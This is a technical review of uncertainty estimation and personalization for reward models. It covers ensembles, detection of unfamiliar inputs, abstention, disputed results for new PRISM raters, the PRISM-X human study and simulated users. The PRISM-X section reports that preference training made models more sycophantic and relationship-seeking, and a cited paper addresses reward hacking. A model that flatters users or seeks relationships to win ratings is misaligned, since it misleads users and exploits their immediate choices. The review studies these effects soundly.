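More recent work supports the general idea. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that its learned score distributions resemble the spread of human ratings and more often have several peaks where people disagree strongly. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found a moderate correlation between predicted and actual variance. However, its models often underestimated disagreement on items that split people into opposing camps, where falling back on the pooled model is most likely to fail someone.

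### Ensembles and the mistakes they share

To measure uncertainty from limited data, developers often train an ensemble of reward models that differ in their random starting points or training examples. The models should agree where the data determine the answer and disagree elsewhere. Developers need to measure disagreement on the gaps between scores, or centre the scores first, because only the gaps affect predictions.

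An ensemble can take little compute. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten scoring layers on one language model, with only 20,480 trainable parameters in total. The layers disagreed about some pairs even though they had learned from the same data. But layers that share a language model also share its weaknesses, so they can all be wrong without disagreeing. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) studied this problem in models that predict how objects move. After ten steps, the error was 2.6 times as large for unfamiliar actions as for familiar ones, but disagreement was only 1.2 times as large. After 50 steps, disagreement was lower for the unfamiliar actions.

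Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain the weakness by dividing each model's error into a part c that all J models share and a part u_j of its own. When the parts are independent,

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1) / J

In an ensemble of four models with Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.2, disagreement is only 0.15, while the error variance is 1.05. With no shared error and Var(u) = 1.4, disagreement rises to 1.05 but the error variance falls to 0.35, so the ensemble that appears less certain is more accurate.

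Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the models' scores alone can reveal the shared error. If every model rates a response 2 points too high, the scores are exactly what they would be if the response were 2 points better. In a cold start, models trained on the same raters may all misjudge a new population in the same way, in which case the ensemble's confidence will be high even though its scores are wrong.

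Shared errors are common in practice. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judge models, which makes them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

Averaging can still improve the scores themselves. In a test on school mathematics, Afrin and Shihab found that five judges together picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average. The language model that wrote the answers was weak, and only 3% of them were correct, so the gain may be larger or smaller in other settings.

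*RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways of estimating uncertainty: two kinds of ensemble, a method that randomly switches off parts of a single model, and a method that measures how thoroughly the training data cover a response's embedding. No method was consistently best, and the choice of method mattered less than the language model's size and earlier training. Methods that used fixed embeddings did better when the model had already learned to predict preferences. Larger models tended to be more overconfident. The study did not test whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better-trained language models.

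### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system can also measure how far a new comparison lies from its training data. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, did this with a reward model that reads both responses together and computes an uncertainty

u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ)

Here φ represents the comparison, λ is a constant and Σ is large in directions that the training comparisons rarely covered. The model divides its score gap by u. The researchers kept u separate from the gap because a small gap may only reflect disagreement among people, and a better judge would not help much with that.

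After training on 6,766 comparisons, the model had higher values of u on two unfamiliar benchmarks than on its own data, and it made more mistakes where u was high. The researchers then sent the most uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a stronger but slower judge model.

| Benchmark and share sent to the judge | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, none | 87.3% | 87.3% |
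| RewardBench, 9% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench, 42% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench, none | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench, 11% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench, 44% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

Sending every pair to the judge gave 92.3% on RewardBench and 88.1% on RM-Bench. Distance from the training data is therefore a useful warning sign on these benchmarks, which largely test whether a model can recognize a correct or safe answer. But it cannot detect concept shift, and a stronger judge may not know what new raters want.

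*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gives each response a range of plausible scores and calibrates it with conformal prediction. This method adjusts the ranges on held-out examples until they contain a chosen share of the known scores, such as 90%. The standard guarantee that the ranges will cover the same share of new scores requires new cases to resemble the held-out ones, so it can also fail for a new population or subject.

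### When to abstain and whom to ask

A system may do better to abstain when a mistake would be serious. Suppose a correct choice is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −λ and abstaining is worth 0. The system should then choose only if its probability p of being right satisfies p − λ(1 − p) > 0, or p > λ / (1 + λ). With λ = 4, it should abstain when p is below 80%. On PRISM, where many models are right about 60% of the time, a well-calibrated model could reach 80% confidence on at most a third of comparisons, so a threshold this strict would leave most decisions to people.

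Developers should apply such a rule outside the model. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told language models the penalty for wrong answers to mathematics problems and allowed them to abstain. The models did not abstain more as the penalty rose, and soon scored worse than if they had never answered. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models made arbitrary assumptions when a question about preferences had no determinate answer. For example, they completed a partial ranking in alphabetical order. Letting models answer "uncertain" fixed this only in some settings.

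In best-of-N selection, the system can abstain by keeping a default response. In reinforcement learning, it can leave out uncertain scores or lower them, so that the language model gets little reward for responses the reward model cannot score reliably. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends human review in high-stakes cases. In its example, a system that manages a computer network should explain the trade-off and ask the operator first if it is unsure whether they would approve a change of route.

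Whom to ask depends on what information is missing. Only the rater can answer a question of personal taste, but a doctor can judge whether a medical answer is correct. Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators and adding their answers to the training data, but they did not test this.

A service should also ask raters about some comparisons that the model is confident about, because shared errors and changes in taste can leave confidence high even when the model is wrong. Liu and colleagues advise developers to keep tracking score distributions and disagreement after release, and to look for responses with high scores but weak independent support. A random sample of 200 comparisons from new raters measures accuracy with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, which is enough to detect the fall from 75% to 40% in the example of the two age groups,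 but not a loss of 2 or 3 points.

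## Whether personalization beats a pooled model for real people

Many of the largest gains from personalization come from tests on simulated raters. For real people who are new to a reward model, most of the evidence comes from the PRISM dataset, and papers that tested the same method on it disagree about whether personalization helps.

### Three results for unseen PRISM raters

Bose and colleagues introduced LoRe, which learns for each rater a few weights on shared basis rewards. Cai and colleagues reran LoRe alongside their own method, MRM, which learns a good starting point for such weights. Lee and colleagues reran LoRe alongside VRF, which represents each rater by a probability distribution. The table gives the pairwise accuracy on unseen PRISM raters reported in each paper.

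| Method | Bose and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model, not trained on PRISM | 57.3% | 59.5% | 54.9% |
| Pooled | 61.0% | 64.2% | 60.2% |
| VPL | 58.2% | 64.0% | 58.8% |
| PAL | 59.0% | 61.4% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 63.1% | 59.7% |
| MRM | not tested | 65.2% | not tested |
| VRF | not tested | not tested | 61.6% |

LoRe beat the pooled model by 10 points in the original paper but lost to it in both reruns. In each paper, the method being introduced scored highest. MRM beat the pooled model by 1.0 point and VRF beat it by 1.4, or about one more correct prediction per hundred comparisons.

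Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a whole language model with 0.6 billion parameters, while the other two studies trained small additions to the fixed embeddings of Skywork-Reward, an 8-billion-parameter reward model already trained on other preference data. Lee and colleagues gave each unseen rater about ten few-shot examples, compared with about four in Bose and colleagues' tests. They also averaged accuracy over comparisons instead of raters, and built each comparison from the highest- and lowest-scored responses in an exchange. Using the highest and lowest scores should have made the test easier, so the weaker starting model probably explains most of their lower scores. But these differences affect every method in the paper, so they don't explain why LoRe lost its lead.

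The gap between the other two papers is harder to explain. Both used Skywork-Reward embeddings, excluded people with fewer than six conversations, divided the rest into equal groups and repeated the test with 20 random splits. Yet in the rerun, LoRe scored 7.9 points lower and the pooled model scored 3.2 points higher. Results varied by only about a point between splits, so an unlucky division of raters doesn't explain the gap. Cai and colleagues attribute LoRe's lower score to overfitting on a few comparisons, but Bose and colleagues had just as few.

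PAL was also affected, scoring 70.8% on seen raters in the original paper and 61.7% in the rerun. This suggests that the two teams prepared or scored the data differently, though neither identifies such a difference.

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* that LoRe's released code does not reproduce its claimed gains over a pooled model. Their own version of LoRe's setup scored 55.59%, almost the same as the 55.55% they give for the original. The 71.0% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well LoRe can perform for new raters. But 55.6% is also well below both reruns, so the results evidently depend heavily on the details of the setup.

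The smaller gains should also be discounted somewhat. MRM's 65.2% came from a newer version of Skywork-Reward. With the older version, which most of the other methods used, MRM scored 64.9%, a lead of 0.7 points. When Lee and colleagues trained VRF with a small set of added weights instead of fine-tuning the whole model, its accuracy fell from 61.6% to 60.6%, and using a language model with 8 billion parameters raised it only to 61.2%. A training choice unrelated to personalization therefore changed accuracy by almost as much as VRF's whole lead.

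Repeating the random split doesn't remove all the uncertainty, because every split reuses the same 1,250 or so people. The small variation between splits shows that the result doesn't depend much on which of them are in training, but it is weaker evidence about whether a one-point gain would appear with different people.

### More comparisons from each rater

On Reddit TL;DR, each unseen rater supplies 50 few-shot examples, so personalization should be easier. The results are more consistent:

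| Training comparisons per seen rater, and method | Bose and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, pooled | 60.0% | 67.8% | 59.0% |
| 100, LoRe | 66.2% | 68.6% | 61.0% |
| 150, pooled | 64.3% | 68.2% | 60.4% |
| 150, LoRe | 66.7% | 68.8% | 61.0% |

LoRe beat the pooled model in all six tests. It led by 0.6 to 2.0 points in the reruns, much less than its 6.2-point lead in one of the original tests. With 150 training comparisons per seen rater, MRM reached 69.8% in Cai and colleagues' experiments, 1.6 points above the pooled model, and VRF reached 62.4% in Lee and colleagues' experiments, 2.0 points above the pooled model.

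These gains are small, but they are better evidence than the PRISM results that personalization helps. The six results are not independent, though, because all three teams used the same small group of raters. Each split also had only 20 unseen raters, and the pooled models were trained on little data. In the original paper, increasing the training data from 100 to 150 comparisons per seen rater raised the pooled model's accuracy by 4.3 points, more than LoRe's remaining lead. A developer with TL;DR's full set of roughly 150,000 comparisons might gain more by training the pooled model on all of it than by personalizing a model trained on 2,000 or 3,000.

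### The worst-served raters

An average can hide poor accuracy for some raters. Cai and colleagues ranked unseen PRISM raters by the model's accuracy for each and reported the average for those at the bottom. The version of MRM in this test averaged 64.9% over all raters.

| Raters | MRM | MRM without meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Worst tenth | 37.9% | 36.1% |
| Worst fifth | 43.9% | 41.9% |
| Worst half | 53.2% | 51.4% |

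If the 38% accuracy figure is reliable, random guessing would be more accurate for a tenth of raters, even with a method that gives extra weight to hard raters. MRM raised accuracy by 1.8 points both for the worst tenth and for raters overall, so it did not narrow the gap between them.

However, luck could produce almost the same figures. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 65% for every rater and the test has ten comparisons from each, roughly the number in Lee and colleagues' version of PRISM. For some raters, the model will get only three or four comparisons right by chance. Under the binomial distribution, accuracy would average 37% for the lowest-scoring tenth of raters, 44% for the lowest fifth and 53% for the lowest half. The reported figures therefore do not show that the model works badly for any group of people.

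Researchers could check this by splitting each rater's test comparisons in two and seeing whether accuracy is low for the same people in both halves. TL;DR is a better test because each rater has more than a thousand test comparisons, although with 20 unseen raters, the worst tenth is only two people. Accuracy also fell sharply for the hardest raters in TL;DR, but Cai and colleagues report below-chance results only for PRISM.

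### PRISM-X: asking people which model they prefer

All these tests measure whether a reward model can predict choices people have already made. *PRISM-X*, which Kirk and colleagues published in May 2026, instead tests whether people prefer the responses of a personalized system. The researchers brought back 530 of the original PRISM participants, from 52 countries, two years after the participants gave their preferences.

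Each participant talked to four language models without knowing which was which:

- The base model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, with no training on PRISM.
- The pooled model was the same model after training on all the PRISM preferences together.
- The personalized model came from P-DPO training, with a separate embedding for each participant.
- The profile-prompted model was an ordinary Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt. Depending on the participant, the model had 8 or 70 billion parameters, and the description contained either demographics alone or demographics with a summary of past preferences written by GPT-4o.

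These are language models, not reward models, but both trained models learned from preference comparisons with a form of direct preference optimization. The results are therefore directly relevant to whether individual preference data are worth using.

Participants had conversations in four areas: anything they liked, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. In each area they wrote an opening prompt, read one response from each of the four models and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them.

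| Model | First choices | Average rating compared with base, out of 100 | Weekly price compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Profile-prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

The prices are hypothetical. Participants gave the most they would pay for each model, but no money changed hands.

Training on preferences clearly helped, and the pooled model achieved three quarters of the personalized model's improvement in ratings. The 3.3-point difference between the two models in first choices narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.054). After the full conversations, their chances of ranking first did not differ significantly, but the 1.5-point difference in ratings remained significant. Personalization therefore seems to have improved the responses slightly,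 by an amount detectable only in the ratings, which use a finer scale.

Participants also judged how likely each model was to know their preferences. Their answers put the models in the same order, and in 79% of opening turns they picked the same response as both their favourite and the most personalized. The pooled model seemed to them almost as personalized as the one that had learned about each of them. People may infer that a response is personalized because they like it.

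None of this measures a cold start, because the personalized model had trained on every participant's earlier preferences and never had to use its generic profile. The pooled model also had the advantage of training on the same people. Kirk and colleagues suggest that it may already be partly personalized, since participants who return to the same subjects in the same style give it clues about what they like. A test with new participants would remove this advantage from both models.

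### Length, flattery and the unseen topic

People tend to prefer longer responses, and training on preferences made responses longer. First responses averaged 262 characters from the profile-prompted model, 306 from the base model and 355 from the two trained models. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of a response being chosen by 1.57. At that rate, the trained models' extra 49 characters would raise the odds by about 25%, which is most of the pooled model's 31% advantage over the base model.

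When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for response length, the personalized model kept a significant advantage over the base model on every main measure, while the pooled model's advantage shrank much more. The adjustment also removed most of the penalty for profile prompts. The trained models wrote first responses of similar length, so length does not explain the small gap between them.

Training also changed what the models wrote. GPT-5.4 graded the responses from 1 to 10 on several traits. The trained models scored 0.50 points higher on sycophancy, which includes flattery and excessive agreement, and 0.63 points higher on relationship-seeking, such as acting like a friend or claiming shared experiences. They also scored 0.46 points higher on specificity. Among responses of equal length, each additional point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 for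 sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking.

If these relationships are causal, the increase in sycophancy added about one point to the ratings and the increase in specificity added about two. Some of the models' success would then come from behavior that may not be good for their users. A reward model that perfectly predicted people's immediate choices would reward that behavior too.

Emotional wellbeing was not a topic in the original PRISM study, but preference results on it did not differ significantly from those on familiar topics, so the benefit of training appears to carry over. This is encouraging for pooled training on new kinds of question. It is weaker evidence about personalization, because the difference between the personalized and pooled models was small and hard to detect even across all topics, so the test could easily miss a change in one topic.

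### Why profile prompts did badly

The researchers were less surprised by the poor result for profile prompts than one might expect, because they used fairly small language models and did not optimize the prompts. They expect profile prompts to work better with the strongest models. The kind of profile also appears to matter. Prompts with demographics alone received an average rating of 52, while those with a written summary of preferences received 59, about the same as the base model and below the personalized model's 65.

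Outdated descriptions are unlikely to be the main problem. When participants reread their 2023 descriptions of how an AI system should behave, 92% agreed that the descriptions still reflected their preferences, even though the share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%. Fewer than half edited their descriptions, and the changes were usually small.

Participants also rated how acceptable they found different ways for a system to learn about them. Methods that rely on what people deliberately tell the system, such as stated preferences and ratings of responses, averaged 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences without asking. Physiological responses and psychological characteristics were the least popular. Chat history fell in between, because participants found it useful but felt that it reduced their control. These ratings favour asking a new user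 a few questions over guessing from a demographic profile, which also predicted preferences poorly.

### How consistent people are

A reward model cannot predict choices people make on a whim, so the consistency of people's own judgments roughly limits its accuracy. In PRISM-X, participants rated and ranked the four models in the same session. The model they rated highest was also the one they ranked first in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

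Kirk and colleagues calculated an average Kendall's τ of 0.57 for the full rankings. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so ignoring ties, the two judgments agreed on (1 + 0.57) / 2, or just under 79%, of pairs. This percentage can be compared with pairwise accuracy.

How accurately a model can predict people's choices depends on why the judgments differ. A model that knew people's taste perfectly would predict 88% of their choices if they were equally unreliable about every pair, and 79% if they had a settled preference about some pairs and none about the rest. Both figures come from the same calculation as for the TL;DR labelers' agreement.

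Reward models score between 60% and 65% on unseen PRISM raters, well below either figure. Rater inconsistency alone therefore probably does not explain the models' weak results, though the comparison is rough. PRISM-X compares whole conversations, not single responses, and participants made both judgments within minutes of each other. They might agree with themselves less after a week, which would lower the ceiling on model accuracy.

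Other measures agreed less. In 72% of cases, participants would pay most for the model they rated highest. But the favourite implied by their behaviour, such as which model they wrote to first and how much they wrote, matched their stated favourite only 30% to 39% of the time. A service that learns from behaviour instead of explicit comparisons may learn something different from what its users say they like.

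### Simulated users compared with the people they imitate

Researchers often test personalization on simulated users because human studies are expensive. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on the person's demographics, description of their values and stated preferences for AI behaviour. In one version, GPT-4o ranked transcripts of the participant's real conversations. In the other, it held its own conversations with the four models and ranked those.

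| Who ranked the models | Matched the participant's top choice | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% | 0 |
| Simulated user, own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| Simulated user, real transcripts | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |

The simulated users got only about a third of the way from guessing to human consistency even with the real transcripts, and a sixth of the way with their own conversations.

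The simulated users did much better at predicting the average. Model strengths estimated from all the rankings together correlated with the human results at 0.98 or 0.99. But a high correlation across four models is easy to get when some of them differ greatly in strength. In the comparison that matters most here, the simulated users who read real transcripts ranked the pooled model above the personalized one, while humans ranked them the other way around. Simulation can therefore show that training on preferences helps, but may not reliably detect the small extra benefit of personalization.

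The simulated users were also biased by the order of the options. In their own conversations, they ranked the model listed first as best 45% of the time and the one listed last 7% of the time. Humans ranked the model in each position as best between 23% and 29% of the time. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order, which easily removes this bias from an average, but the bias still makes individual predictions worse.

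Real participants wrote tersely and informally and rarely flattered the model, while the simulated ones wrote polished messages, repeated details from their profiles and often agreed with whatever the model had written. The simulated participants favoured general policy debates such as universal basic income, and only humans raised certain sensitive subjects, including abortion. Human conversations about emotional wellbeing were the most varied of all, but the simulated ones on that topic closely resembled one another. Testing a personalized model on these simulated users would therefore cover much less variety than real use.

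The differences affected the models' behaviour too. In conversations with real people, a more sycophantic message from either side tended to make the other's reply more sycophantic. When a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model became less so. Simulated conversations could therefore hide sycophancy that builds up over several turns with real people.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and giving it a written profile is a basic method. Kirk and colleagues expect newer techniques to do better, but their results still apply to much of the existing evidence for personalization, which comes from simulated users of this kind or simpler ones.

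### Whether a more accurate reward model produces better responses

PRISM-X tested language models, but most papers on personalized reward models measure only pairwise accuracy. Rezk and colleagues tested whether higher accuracy leads to better responses. They used reward-guided decoding, in which a language model proposes several possible next tokens, a reward model scores each one, and the system picks the token with the best combination of probability and reward. This method needs no separate training for each user, but it requires the reward model to score unfinished responses, and most reward models are trained on complete ones.

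The researchers first checked whether the combined score could tell preferred responses from rejected ones. On TL;DR, reward accuracy only weakly predicted this ability. Across methods, Kendall's τ between the two was 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the size of the language model. A τ of 0.2 means that the more accurate of two reward models also does better in guided decoding only 60% of the time. LoRe did well on both measures, with 82.6% reward accuracy, compared with 73.7% for the pooled model, and 81% accuracy when its combined score was used. However, Rezk and colleagues describe the preferences in this version of TL;DR as binary and stylistic, so they may be much easier to personalize for than the original judgments.

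On PRISM, the pooled reward model was the most accurate, at 77.9%, followed by PReF at 74.3%, VPL at 68.4% and LoRe at 66.0%. These scores come from a subset of the test data. They all match whole numbers of correct answers if the subset had 139 comparisons, one for each new rater, and the researchers averaged three runs. The standard error would then be about 3.5 points, so the pooled model's lead over PReF is uncertain. The pooled model also came first on the full test set.

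On PRISM, VPL had the best combined score with the two smaller language models, despite its lower reward accuracy. Rezk and colleagues describe this as a complete reversal, but the pooled model was slightly ahead with the two larger models.

Their most direct test uses Pref-LaMP, a dataset of titles that researchers gave their own papers. The system reads an abstract and writes a title, and ROUGE-1 measures how many words the generated title shares with the real one. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter language model.

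| Method | Reward accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | none | 45.5 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 45.8 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| Pooled reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt, no reward model | none | 48.9 |

LoRe and the pooled model differed by 19 points in accuracy but produced equally good titles. Putting relevant examples in the prompt worked better than any reward model. It led by 2.9 points at this size and by 1.7 with a 3-billion-parameter model, though the abstract gives a lead of 3 to 5 points. With smaller language models, guided decoding worked better than prompting with examples.

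This is a useful warning, but it does not show that reward accuracy is irrelevant. Guidance from these three reward models raised ROUGE-1 by at most half a point, so they had little influence on the titles, and a more accurate model had little chance to help. The accuracy test is also a doubtful measure of personal taste. Each rejected title came from a similar paper by someone else, so a pooled model could often reject it for not fitting the abstract, without any information about the author's style.

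The results also don't cover other uses of a reward model. Rezk and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, which they consider too expensive to run for each user, or best-of-N selection, which they consider too slow. Best-of-N selection scores complete responses, as in training, so accuracy may matter more there. Lee and colleagues tested best-of-N selection with unseen PRISM raters, and VRF's selections had the highest win rate against the pooled model's. But the eight candidate responses used styles derived from VRF's own basis rewards, which may have favoured VRF, and GPT-5.1 judged the results using each rater's profile. Given the PRISM-X findings, a simulated user's judgement is weak evidence of what the real person would prefer.

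Rezk and colleagues also show why a reward model should not be used to evaluate text generated with its own guidance. Their pooled reward model scored guided titles above unguided ones 99.9% of the time, although the guided titles improved ROUGE-1 by only half a point.

### How defenders of personalization reply

Ryan and colleagues point out that their tests typically had fewer than 25 comparisons per person, while a company could learn from hundreds of conversations with the same user. The TL;DR results give some support to the idea that more data per person helps personalization, since LoRe beat the pooled model when new raters supplied 50 comparisons. This is a good argument for personalizing a service for established users, but it does not apply to a cold start, where data are scarce.

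Another reply is that researchers have compared good methods with weak versions of the alternatives. Kirk and colleagues make this point about their own profile prompts, and retrieved examples succeeded in Rezk and colleagues' test, which suggests that prompting improves with larger models. But weak baselines can also make personalization look better than it is. Bose and colleagues kept most of the original settings for VPL and PAL when running them on datasets those settings were not designed for, and LoRe's large lead over both methods on PRISM disappeared in the reruns.

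Personalization has little to add when most people agree about most pairs, so its defenders can also argue that the benchmarks contain too little real disagreement. Ryan and colleagues filtered PersonalRewardBench to correct for this. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama as the base, the pooled model still scored 64.3% on the benchmark's PRISM questions, compared with 58.2% for VPL, 56.5% for GPO and 54.2% for PAL.

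That result weakens the objection but doesn't settle it. The pooled model had the advantage of training on the unfiltered data. More importantly, judge models may disagree about a pair because it is difficult rather than because people have different tastes, and PRISM lacks the repeated judgments that could distinguish these causes.
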